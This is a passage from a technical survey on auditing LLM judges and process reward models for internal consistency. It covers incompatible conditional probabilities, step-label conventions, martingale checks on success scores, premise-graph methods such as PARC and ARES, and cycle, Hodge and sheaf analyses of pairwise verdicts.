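Emerson's proof implies that the auditor can fix x₂ and y₂ and vary only the other two. This still takes about a million checks with ten binary labels in each group, and about a trillion with twenty. Emerson also proves that deciding compatibility is co-NP-complete when the conditionals are positive and given as arithmetic circuits, which are compact programs of additions and multiplications that can imitate many neural networks. One failed equation quickly proves incompatibility, but a fast general method for confirming compatibility would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

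The proof builds conditionals that are compatible only if a given logical formula is true in every case. Real judges may be easier to check than these constructions. Still, an audit that samples combinations can find incompatibilities but can't certify that there are none.

When some probabilities are zero, the equation above can hold everywhere even though a longer loop of conditionals is inconsistent. The problem also becomes PSPACE-complete, a class believed to be harder still. Even when a joint distribution exists, it may have no compact description.

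How many questions does a good projection need? Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, study d binary labels and a model that gives the exact probability of each label given all the others. The auditor sees B answers to randomly chosen questions and fits a joint distribution with one term for each label and one for each pair. Some disagreement will remain however many questions the auditor asks, because the model's answers may be incompatible or the joint distribution too simple. The extra error that comes from seeing only B answers is, up to a constant factor,

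min( R√(d/B), d²/B )

where R limits the overall size of the terms in the fitted distribution. When B is below about d³/R², the first expression is smaller, and halving the extra error takes four times as many questions. Above that point it takes only twice as many.

The theorem holds when the number of labels d is large, the links are weak, and the number of questions B is between a constant times d³ and the cube root of (d × 2ᵈ⁻¹). If that constant is 1, this range is empty for 2 to 44 labels, and at 45 labels it starts at about 91,000 questions. The theorem describes how the number of questions needed grows, but it can't be used to set that number for an audit of ten linked items.

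In a second experiment in the same paper, Wu and colleagues used TabPFN-v2, a model that predicts missing columns in tables, on data about mushrooms and bank customers, with three splits of each. For two columns A and B, they kept the model's separate predictions for each column fixed and fitted a joint distribution to its conditional predictions. Fitting both directions (A given B and B given A) together cut the average disagreement by 50% to 67% on the bank data and by about 98% on the mushroom data, compared with treating the columns as independent.

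Fitting one direction alone was much less reliable. Fitting only B given A made the match for A given B worse than under independence in all six splits. Fitting only A given B improved the other direction on the mushroom data but had no clear effect on the bank data. TabPFN-v2 isn't a judge, but incompatible conditionals from any source can cause the same problem. In the two-comment example, fitting A given B perfectly gives the other direction an odds ratio of 6, while the judge's own ratio is 1.5, which is closer to the ratio of 1 under independence. An auditor who projects a judge's answers onto a joint distribution should therefore fit both directions and report the remaining error for each.

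## Checking step labels in a chain of reasoning

The steps of an argument are linked items, because later steps rest on earlier ones. Some of the evaluators that label steps are prompted judges, and others are process reward models, which are trained to score a solution step by step. Researchers use "correct" in several senses when they describe a step, and each sense puts a different constraint on the labels. An auditor who applies the wrong constraint will find violations where the evaluator made no mistake.

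### What "correct" means for a step

Suppose a garden measures 6 metres by 4, fencing costs $2 a metre, and a bag of seed covers 3 square metres. Someone asks what a fence around the garden would cost and how many bags of seed the garden needs. A model answers in five steps:

1. The area is 6 × 4 = 24 square metres.
2. The perimeter is 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 22 metres.
3. One bag of seed covers 3 square metres.
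4. The fence costs 22 × $2 = $44.
5. The garden needs 24 / 3 = 8 bags.

Step 2 is false, because the perimeter is 20 metres. Step 4 rests on step 2, and step 5 rests on steps 1 and 3. Three conventions give this solution different labels:

| Step | Own validity | Soundness | Whole prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3 | correct | correct | incorrect |
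| 4 | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| 5 | correct | correct | incorrect |

A step is correct under own validity if it follows from the problem and the steps it uses, even if those steps are false. It is correct under soundness if it also uses only sound steps. A prefix is the solution up to and including a given step, and a prefix label records whether the prefix contains any error.

Own-validity labels don't constrain each other, so all 32 combinations of five labels are possible. Soundness labels allow only 15, since step 4 can be correct only if step 2 is, and step 5 only if steps 1 and 3 are. Prefix labels can't return to correct after an error, which leaves six combinations, one for each step where the first error could fall and one for a solution without errors.

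Two perfect evaluators would therefore disagree on three of the five steps if one judged each step's own validity and the other judged prefixes. An auditor can get a stricter check by asking one evaluator to judge both the validity and the soundness of each step, because a step is sound exactly when it is valid and all the steps it uses are sound.

Published work labels steps in different ways. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to decide whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, which is close to own validity. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels prefixes, on the grounds that later steps inherit an error and their own correctness becomes ill-defined. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training label as the position of the first error and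 gives a similar reason for it.

This choice limits what the common benchmarks can measure. ProcessBench, which Gadetsky and colleagues use, tests whether an evaluator finds the first error or correctly reports that there is none. A process reward model could get a perfect score on it and still label the prefix one step past the first error as correct.

### Errors that the solution repairs

To audit prefix labels, the auditor counts the steps that the evaluator labels correct after its first "incorrect". If the evaluator gives probabilities, the probability that the prefix is free of errors must never rise as steps are added. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that many process reward models are trained to classify each prefix separately, so nothing prevents a rise.

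A rise isn't always a mistake, though, because current models often correct themselves. If the garden solution went on to say "wait, the perimeter is 20 metres, so the fence costs $40", it would still contain an error, but its answer would no longer rest on one. Gan and colleagues therefore ask whether an unresolved error remains. Their model estimates a probability b that a step breaks a valid solution and a probability r that it repairs an invalid one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

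p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.3, b = 0.05 and r = 0.6, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.705. If repair is impossible, r is zero and the probability can never rise, which is the ordinary prefix rule. An auditor who allows repairs should read the steps where the score rises sharply, since a rise is justified only if the step fixes an earlier error.

### Scores that predict the final answer

A process reward model may instead estimate whether the solution will reach the correct final answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines a prefix's success probability as the chance that a given language model will reach that answer if it continues from the prefix. Researchers call this language model the policy.

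This probability can stay high after an error. A policy that often rechecks its sums might still get both answers right after step 2 of the garden solution. If the question had asked only about the seed, the false perimeter wouldn't matter. Correct answers also often come from bad arguments. Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students check 117 correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the students found sound reasoning in only 58.

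The constraint on success scores links a prefix to everything that could follow it:

score of prefix = Σ P(next step) × score of prefix with that step added

The sum is over all the steps the policy might write next. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) gives a short proof that the true success probability is a martingale, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) derives the same property for the prefix scores that minimise squared error.

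For the averaging test, the auditor samples next steps from the policy, scores each extended prefix and compares the average with the original prefix's score. If a prefix scores 0.6 and its continuations average 0.8, the evaluator is inconsistent by 0.2. With 20 continuations whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.07, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only five continuations, the standard error rises to 0.13, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

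The auditor must sample the next steps from the policy that the score refers to, since a stronger model's steps can correctly receive a higher average score. The auditor must also keep every sampled step, because search methods that discard weak steps raise the average even when the evaluator is not at fault.

A cruder check needs only one continuation. If the policy gives the next step a probability of 0.95, adding that step can't change the score by more than 0.05, because all the alternatives together have a probability of only 0.05. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a similar idea in training, pulling the scores of neighbouring prefixes together more strongly when the policy was likely to write what came next.

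An auditor can also check how scores change over whole solutions. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* proves that when the outcome is either success or failure, the squared changes in the true success probability, from a prefix where it is p through to the outcome, add up to p(1 − p) on average. So if an evaluator satisfies the averaging rule, the squared changes in its score can't add up to more, on average, than the same formula applied to its score at the prefix. For many solutions sampled from a prefix with a score of 0.6, the limit is 0.24. An evaluator that exceeds the limit is reacting too strongly to steps, and the auditor can detect this without knowing the right answers.

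Scores can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. A model would pass if it gave every prefix 0.6, or if it added 0.1 to every true probability. *Know What You Don't Know* found that the leading process reward models of the time often overestimated the chance of success, a fault that may show up only when someone compares the scores with outcomes.

A model can also fail the consistency check and still be useful for ranking solutions. Suppose the next step is equally likely to lead to a success probability of 1 or 0.2, so the prefix's own probability is 0.6. A model that reports the squares of these probabilities scores the prefix 0.36, but its scores for the continuations average 0.52. It still ranks all the prefixes correctly, so it can be used to choose the best of several solutions, but deciding how many more solutions to sample requires the actual probabilities.

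Some training labels cause consistency failures even in a model that learns them perfectly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method that samples several continuations from a step and labels the step correct if at least one reaches the right answer. With eight continuations, a prefix whose success probability is 0.25 gets the label "correct" 90% of the time. If the next step is equally likely to change that probability to 0 or 0.5, the extended prefixes get the label 0% and 99.6% of the time, respectively. The model would therefore score the original prefix 0.90 and the extended prefixes 0.50 on average.

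These labels are also a poor substitute for step correctness. Xie and colleagues generated them with seven Qwen2.5 policy models, and the labels matched human step labels only 61% to 67% of the time. The larger models did no better. The policy sometimes repaired a wrong step or made a mistake after a correct one. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from different labeling conventions, and sampling more continuations would not remove it.

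The averaging test should compare the evaluator's scores with each other rather than with a handful of outcomes, because small samples are noisy. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model on the number of successes among 16 continuations. If the success probability is 0.6, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.12, so two such rates for the same prefix can easily differ by 0.2. Their model also estimates how reliable each of its scores is, which an auditor could use to check whether the large gaps occur at prefixes with low estimated reliability.

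### Following errors through the premise graph

Checking soundness requires a premise graph, with an arrow to each step from every earlier step it uses. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and contains nothing unnecessary. A step can have more than one such set, for example when two earlier steps state the same fact and either could be used.

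PARC first has a language model read the solution up to each step and list that step's premises. The judge then checks the step's calculations and, separately, whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing the other steps. Finding premises by asking about every pair of steps separately took more calls and was less precise, because the models tended to include indirect dependencies.

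A step that fails either check is a native error. Finally, a program follows the graph to find steps that passed both checks but depend on an incorrect step, and marks them as accumulation errors. In the garden solution, step 2 is a native error, step 4 is an accumulation error, and the other three steps are correct.

The program enforces the soundness rule on PARC's final labels, so their violation rate is always zero regardless of how the judge performs. To audit the judge, the auditor has to ask it directly whether each step is sound and compare its answers with the graph.

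Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to problems from four mathematics datasets, including some correct solutions in which GPT-4o had inserted errors. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

Judging with premises instead of the full prefix raised accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems from 68.5% to 79.8% for GPT-4o and from 71.4% to 81.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. The next table shows accuracy by step type in solutions with wrong answers.

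| Judge and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full prefix | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full prefix | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The largest gains are on accumulation errors, which PARC finds by following arrows but the full-prefix judge had to recognise by itself. The program could follow the same arrows using verdicts from a judge that saw the full prefix, so these gains are weak evidence that hiding the other steps helps. The gains of 7 and 14 points on native errors are better evidence, though PARC also splits the judgement into two questions, which may have contributed.

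### ARES and uncertain premises

PARC treats each verdict as final. If the judge is 60% sure of step 2, PARC accepts it and carries no doubt forward to step 4. ARES, a method from You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, carries the doubt forward by sampling which earlier claims hold:

1. Start with the facts given in the problem.
2. Ask the judge for the probability that the claims kept so far entail the next step.
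3. Keep that step with this probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the solution, then repeat the whole process many times.
5. Score each step by its average probability over all the runs.

Suppose the judge gives step 2 of the garden solution a probability of 0.6. It gives step 4 a probability of 0.95 when step 2 is among the claims kept, and 0.05 when it isn't. Step 4 then scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. If the judge were better at arithmetic and gave step 2 only 0.1, step 4 would score 0.14. Step 5 would score high in both cases because it doesn't depend on step 2.

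The method samples because the number of combinations doubles with every step. If d is the accepted chance that any of the m estimates misses by more than e, the number of runs needed is

N = log(2m/d) / (2e²)

This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than e with probability at most 2exp(−2Ne²). Multiplying this bound by m covers all the steps, and N is found by setting the result equal to d. For ten steps, d = 0.05 and e = 0.1, N is about 300. N grows slowly with the number of steps, so a solution with 100 steps needs about 415 runs with the same d and e. You and colleagues give 265 for ten steps, which corresponds to d = 0.1.

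Three hundred runs of ten steps involve 3,000 judgements, but many repeat the same question. If the given facts are always included, there are at most 811 different questions, and a program can store and reuse the answers. In the experiments, ARES needed between 3% and 31% of the number of samples given by the formula.

The guarantee covers only sampling error. With enough runs, the score is close to what this judge's probabilities imply, but if the judge wrongly accepts step 2, ARES will too.

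The next table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F-scores for correct and incorrect steps.

| Dataset | ARES | Each step judged with the full prefix | All steps judged in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

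ARES did not clearly beat the better of the two alternatives on PRMBench or DeltaBench. Its large gains were on the other two datasets, which the team built by removing a rule or an ingredient so that everything depending on it became unsound. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, ARES scored 0.636 on PRMBench against 0.675 for the single call, but it again led on ClaimTrees, 0.723 to 0.502.

Part of the gain on ClaimTrees comes from the labeling convention. In one example, claim 7 derives a symbol called SG using a nonexistent rule, and claim 8 correctly applies a real rule to SG. The full-prefix judge gave claim 8 a probability of 1.00. This is correct under own validity, because claim 8 follows from the claims before it, but it is a mistake under the dataset's labels, which are based on soundness. The result therefore doesn't show that claim 7 misled the judge.

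The convention also affects which score to use. You et al. had each method choose between an original PRMBench solution and a corrupted copy. Using the average score over all steps, the full-prefix judge chose correctly 79% of the time and ARES 73%. Using only the last step's score, these rates fell to 24% and 66%. A valid last step can follow from a false earlier step, so a user who looks only at the end of a solution needs a soundness score.

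### Premises only or the full prefix?

If a judge sees only a step's premises, nothing else in the solution can sway it. This protection matters more when unrelated steps often change verdicts. In a test on ClaimTrees, You and colleagues found that irrelevant claims made the other methods less accurate, but that longer chains hurt them more. When the team instead inserted errors that no later step used, all the methods did equally well, so such errors did little harm in these artificial proofs.

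In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested judges on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid. A judge that read each proof as a whole rejected eight of the ten, while an agent that had to justify each step from a minimal list of statements rejected all ten. The two proofs that the first judge missed presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. Sun attributes these failures to "context poisoning", in which plausible text hides a flaw. But the agent also wrote out every step in detail and rechecked its objections, so the restricted context may not explain why it did better.

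The agent also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of these proofs relied on a convention of its field that a certain kind of group is linear. The agent had not learned the convention and did not accept it as an assumption, so the step lacked a premise. The judge that read the whole proof did not flag the missing premise.

Hiding context similarly lowers accuracy in ordinary mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues tested solutions with correct answers to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They report that showing only the premises instead of the full prefix reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o, from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 90.6% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall.

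Missing premises probably explain some of these losses. GPT-4o found 90% of the premises on MATH, but if it misses each one independently, it would find all the premises of a three-premise step only 73% of the time. A missing premise can cause two opposite mistakes. If the graph lacks the arrow from step 2 to step 4 of the garden solution, the judge may reject step 4 because the source of the 22 is missing. Or it may check that 22 × 2 is 44 and accept the step, and the program then won't pass on the error from step 2.

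An extra premise can make the program that propagates errors mislabel a step. If step 2 is wrong and the graph wrongly includes an arrow from it to step 5, the program marks step 5 as an accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that an extra premise does no harm because the judge can still verify the step, but that verification doesn't prevent the program's mistake. On MATH, about 30% of the premises GPT-4o listed were wrong. Even so, replacing the models' premises with o1-preview's changed accuracy by less than 4 points for all three judges tested.

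A compromise is to show the judge everything before the step but have it list the premises the step relies on. A program can then use these premises to carry errors forward to later steps, and the judge can still see any premise left off the list. Judging step by step can help even when nothing is hidden. Guo and colleagues show the judge the later steps too, but tell it to base its verdict only on the problem and the earlier steps. Compared with judging whole solutions, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F-score for finding flawed solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%.

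*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) leaves less to the judge by translating a solution into a structured form in which every step lists its premises. A program checks that each premise appears earlier and repeats the calculations, so it would catch the wrong perimeter in the garden solution without a judge. A language model examines only what the program can't check, one step at a time. The model that extracts the facts from the question doesn't see the solution, so it can't adjust those facts to fit an error.

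*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into formal logic. A step is valid if a solver shows that its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Each step must also state its background assumptions, such as that a father is a parent, which would help with the kind of gap that stopped Sun's agent.

A solver gives the same verdict every time, but a step that fails the check may still be valid, because the translation can fail or the solver can be unable to decide. On FOLIO's logic problems, 76% of Gemini 2.5's steps went unverified, compared with 39% for GPT-5-nano and 35% for GPT-4o-mini, yet Gemini 2.5 gave the most correct answers of the three. Hu and colleagues treat undecided steps as partly correct, and an auditor should likewise count them separately from steps that the solver refutes.

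None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a step that isn't a premise. An auditor can measure that effect by applying the locality test from the previous section to the steps of a solution. In the garden example, the judge would label step 5 several times with the perimeter given as 22 metres, and several times with it corrected to 20 and step 4 adjusted to match. Apart from noise, the label of step 5 should stay the same under own validity or soundness but change under the prefix convention.

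## When every local check passes and the whole is still inconsistent

Suppose an auditor uses a judge to evaluate whether pairs of comments deserve the same label, toxic or not toxic. The judge's verdicts are that A and B match, B and C match, and A and C differ. Any two of these verdicts can be true together, but all three can't, because the first two imply that A and C deserve the same label.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses the same three constraints to show how AI agents can each agree with their neighbours and still produce an impossible result. The problem can stay hidden when the judge only judges pairs of comments. If it also labels each comment by itself, at least one of its three pairwise verdicts must contradict those labels, so asking for individual labels exposes the problem with little extra work.

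Checking three items at a time would catch this case, but the same contradiction can spread over a ring of any length. If ten comments form a ring and the judge says "same" for nine of the links and "different" for the tenth, the ten verdicts contradict each other, even though any nine of them can be true together. So no fixed group size is large enough in general. Checking pairs is enough, however, when each judgement only confines the same unknown score to a range, because if every two ranges overlap, they all share a point.

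### The same trap with probabilities

If A and C have different labels, B must differ from at least one of them. It follows that

P(A ≠ C) ≤ P(A ≠ B) + P(B ≠ C)

A judge that gives 0.1 for A and B, 0.1 for B and C, and 0.35 for A and C breaks this rule, since the first two allow at most 0.2. Yet each pair looks fine:

| Pair | Both toxic | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
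| A and B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.325 |

Every row is a valid distribution that gives each of its comments a 50% chance of being toxic, so the rows agree wherever they overlap. But no joint distribution over the three comments has all of the rows as marginals.

For a longer ring, the auditor picks any odd number k of its links, adds up their probabilities of "different", and subtracts the probabilities of "different" on the other links. For consistent judgments, the result is at most k − 1. On a triangle, k = 1 gives the rule above. With k = 3, the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2, because three yes/no labels can't all differ from each other.

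Shavit (2026) explains in *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* that a ring of yes/no judgements fits a joint distribution exactly when all these inequalities hold, provided each item has the same probability in both of its pairs. Shavit measures the severity of a failure by the contextual fraction, the share of responses that no joint distribution can reproduce. On a ring, this equals the amount by which the worst inequality fails. In the example, it is 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15.

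Judges often won't meet this condition. If a judge gives B a 50% chance of being toxic when it appears with A and 56% when it appears with C, Shavit's correction subtracts the shift of 0.06, leaving 0.09. The shift is itself an inconsistency, but comparing the two pairs would reveal it. Shavit proposes the test for human participants and has not yet run it.

### When pairs are enough

Whether local checks are sufficient depends on how the groups of items overlap. Suppose an evaluator gives a probability table for each of several groups, and any two tables agree on the items they share. This pairwise agreement guarantees a joint distribution that fits all the tables if and only if the pattern of groups is acyclic. Nikolai Vorob'ev identified these patterns in 1962, and Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis found the corresponding result for database tables in 1983. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020)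 prove a general theorem that covers both in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*.

The test for an acyclic pattern, which *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) uses to restate Vorob'ev's theorem, has two steps that the auditor repeats for as long as possible:

1. Delete any item that belongs to only one group.
2. Delete any group that lies entirely inside another.

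A pattern of groups is acyclic if the auditor can delete everything by repeatedly removing any item that belongs to only one group and any group that lies inside another. In the chain {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D}, the auditor can delete A, then the remaining group {B}, which lies inside {B, C}, then item B, and so on. With {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C}, the auditor can't delete anything, because every item belongs to two groups and no group lies inside another. Adding the group {A, B, C} makes the pattern acyclic, since all three pairs lie inside it. If a judge gives one table for all three comments and each pair's table agrees with it, that table is the joint distribution.

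The proof for acyclic patterns builds the joint distribution one group at a time, as *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) describes. For a chain of three comments, it is

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B)

With the first two rows of the table, this gives a joint distribution in which A and C differ with probability 0.18. The construction works because nothing else constrains A and C. Once the judge also gives a table for A and C, the tables form a cycle. They may still be consistent, but agreement between them no longer guarantees it.

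### Choosing the checks

Forum replies form a tree because each reply answers only one comment. If a judge estimates a joint probability table for every comment and each of its replies, the auditor only has to confirm that each comment has the same probability in every table that includes it. Links between comments by the same author can create loops, which need additional checks.

Same/different verdicts need few extra checks. Heng gives a method that takes one check per independent loop, and a graph with E links, V items and c separate parts has E − V + c independent loops. The auditor picks enough links to connect the items in each part without forming a loop, gives one item in each part an arbitrary label, and follows the verdicts on those links to label the rest. Each unused link then provides one check. A thread of 1,000 comments with 999 reply links and 50 other links needs only 50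 checks, although it may contain far more than 50 loops.

Checking only a set of independent loops can miss inconsistencies between probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.25 that D differs from each of A, B and C, 0.5 that A differs from B, and 0.1 that C differs from each of A and B. This graph has three independent loops, and the three triangles that include D all pass. The triangle A, B, C fails because 0.5 is more than 0.1 + 0.1. The auditor has to check the other loops too or, for a small group, use a linear program to test whether any joint distribution fits. With ten yes/no labels, the program has 1,024 unknowns.

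For general constraints on labels, the running time depends mainly on how interconnected the loops are. Heng cites a standard method that takes roughly n × dʷ⁺¹ steps for n items with d possible labels each, where w is the graph's treewidth. Treewidth is 1 for a tree, 2 for a ring and n − 1 when every item is linked to every other. A ring of 100 yes/no items therefore takes about 800 steps, while 30 fully linked items take over 30 billion. Larger sets of densely linked items need approximate inference.

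Loop errors occur in real data. Heng examined 45 public networks that match terms across formal vocabularies, and in 23 of them a chain of "same as" links joined two terms that one vocabulary keeps separate. When language-model agents with different partial views merged such vocabularies, 9 of 40 merges had this fault, and a pairwise check caught none. A check of the whole network removed all nine. These agents weren't evaluators, but a judge that decides whether two records describe the same person would produce the same kind of verdict.

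### Why triples are enough in a complete tournament

Comparisons are easier to audit than same/different verdicts when the judge has compared every pair and declared no ties, because any cycle of more than three answers then contains a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and so on until the last answer beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, the auditor can leave out B and still have a cycle, one answer shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a circular triad.

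Because the argument needs only one chord in each cycle, checking triples is enough whenever every cycle of four or more compared answers has a chord, even if some pairs have not been compared. Without a chord, a four-item cycle can be inconsistent even when every three-item check passes, as in the example from Liu and colleagues.

Ties can hide a cycle from a check of triads, just as missing pairs can. If A ties with C and B ties with D, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A contains no circular triad. The stricter tie rule that Wang and colleagues use would flag this cycle, though the rule has other drawbacks. Treating order-dependent verdicts as undecided is otherwise sensible, but it can also remove the chords that would have exposed a cycle.

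The number of triples that can be checked falls quickly when pairs are missing. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Rank?* that if an auditor samples each pair with probability p, all three pairs of a triple are present with probability p³. With 20 answers and 40% of pairs sampled, about 73 of the 1,140 triples are complete. The same sample has, on average, about 134 rings of four answers in which neither diagonal pair was compared. These rings need their own check, and they outnumber the complete triples.

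The 73 triples can still give an unbiased estimate of how often the judge's verdicts would be circular if it compared every pair, as long as the sampling doesn't depend on the verdicts. They can't show that the roughly 76 verdicts collected fit a ranking. To check that, the auditor can search the whole graph for cycles by repeatedly removing any answer that hasn't lost to any answer still present. If some answers can't be removed, there is a cycle among them. The search detects cycles of any length and takes time proportional to the number of answers and comparisons.

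Checking every triple of items in one run gives little information about whether a second run will agree with it. Pokharel and colleagues had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models compare people who needed housing services or emergency care. Llama's verdicts had the lowest rate of circular triads, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

### Splitting the inconsistency by loop length

A cycle search uses only the winner of each comparison. Hodge decomposition, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, applied to rankings, also uses the margins. Let mᵢⱼ be the margin by which answer i beats answer j, such as the judge's log-odds, with a negative margin for a loss. The method has three steps:

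1. Find the scores s that minimise Σ wᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ − mᵢⱼ)², where wᵢⱼ is the weight of each comparison, such as the number of runs.
2. Subtract the fitted differences sᵢ − sⱼ from the margins. The remainder is cyclic, meaning that the weighted margins left at each answer add up to zero.
3. Split this remainder into a part made of triangle cycles and a harmonic part, which adds up to zero around every triangle of compared answers but not around some longer loop.

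The squared sizes of the three parts, computed with the same weights, add up to the squared size of the judge's original margins. An auditor can therefore report how much of that total fits a ranking, how much comes from triangles and how much from longer loops.

In one example, four answers form a ring with equal weights. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, C beats D by 1, and D ties with A. The best scores are 0.375 for A, 0.125 for B, −0.125 for C and −0.375 for D.

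| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| D over A | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The squared margins add up to 3 and the squared cyclic parts to 2.25, so 75% of the squared flow is cyclic. All of the cyclic flow is harmonic, because the judge compared neither A with C nor B with D, which leaves no triangles to check. A cycle search would also find nothing, since the three wins fit the ranking A, B, C, D. The inconsistency is in the margins: if they are log-odds, each win is a 73% preference, and the three wins together imply that A should beat D with 95% probability, but the judge gave 50%.

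If D had beaten A instead, the comparisons would form a full cycle, and the winner would depend on which comparison was missing. Removing D's win over A puts A on top, while removing A's win over B puts B on top. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends choosing pairs so that triangles fill every loop, which makes the harmonic part always zero. Its method, designed for human raters, also separates out position bias. If a judge prefers A by 0.8 when A comes first and B by 0.2 when B comes first, half the sum, 0.5, is position bias and half the difference, 0.3, is the preference for A.

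A simple way to fill every loop with triangles is to compare one reference answer with all the others, so that any other comparison completes a triangle. If the margins then add up to zero around every triangle, they add up to zero around every loop. Jiang and colleagues warn that this doesn't hold for plain wins and losses. If a reference answer E beats A, B, C and D, no triangle with E is circular, but A can still beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat A. An auditor with only wins and losses should therefore use the cycle search.

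### Reading the cyclic share

A judge can be consistent and still have a large cyclic share. If an auditor records every win as a margin of 1, even a perfect ranking has a cyclic part, because the best answer beats the worst by the same margin as it beats the second best. For ten perfectly ranked answers, the cyclic share is 27%. Log-odds avoid this problem only if they grow in proportion to the gap in quality, and for many judges they may not.

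Noise also raises the cyclic share, by an amount that depends on the graph. If the margins were only independent random errors of equal variance, the share would average (E − n + 1) / E for a connected graph with n answers and E comparisons. That is 25% for the ring of four but 75% for 20 answers and 76 comparisons. A share of 75% would therefore be suspicious in the ring but is what noise alone would produce on average in the larger graph. As with circular triads, the auditor can estimate a noise floor by redrawing the margins from repeated runs.

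Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency comes from triangles, the order of closely ranked answers is unreliable, but the order of widely separated ones may still hold. A large harmonic part, in their reading, casts doubt on the whole ranking. The split depends on which pairs the auditor chose, a limitation that *HodgePhaseNet* (2026) acknowledges in its proposal to use the decomposition inside language models. In the ring of four, suppose the judge also compares A with C and prefers A by 2, as the first two margins imply. The harmonic part disappears, and the inconsistency now shows up in the triangle A, C, D. Harmonic shares from audits with different graphs are therefore not comparable.

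The harmonic part is also a poor guide to which comparison is faulty, because it usually spreads over nearly every comparison in the graph. In the table, all four comparisons have a cyclic part of 0.75, although one wrong margin could have caused it. Jiang and colleagues propose a second calculation that concentrates the harmonic part on as few comparisons as possible. This can show the auditor where to look, but the auditor can't tell from the ring alone which of its four margins is wrong.

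### What sheaf methods add

Some recent work uses sheaves to locate conflicts. A sheaf on a graph assigns each node a set of possible data and each link a rule for comparing the data at its two ends. A global section is a choice of data at each node such that all the comparisons pass. A node can be a single item, a rater, a document or a separate call to a judge.

Sargsyan (2026), in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, uses a sheaf to model sources that rank overlapping sets of alternatives. Two sources are linked if they share alternatives, and the link is conflicting if they rank the shared alternatives in different orders. The method lists the pairs of sources that conflict. Hodge decomposition, by contrast, measures conflict among the alternatives and doesn't identify which sources disagree.

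This method would suit a judge that ranks answers in overlapping batches, because the auditor could see which calls contradict each other. But finding no contradictions between pairs of calls doesn't guarantee a consistent overall ranking. If one call ranks A over B, a second B over C and a third C over A, any two calls share only one answer, so no pair is contradictory, yet the three can't be combined into a single ranking. To catch such cases, Sargsyan merges the rankings into one graph and searches it for cycles, which an auditor could do without sheaves. Sargsyan also concedes that the method doesn't use the more advanced mathematics of sheaves. The experiments use simulated rankings and illustrative examples.

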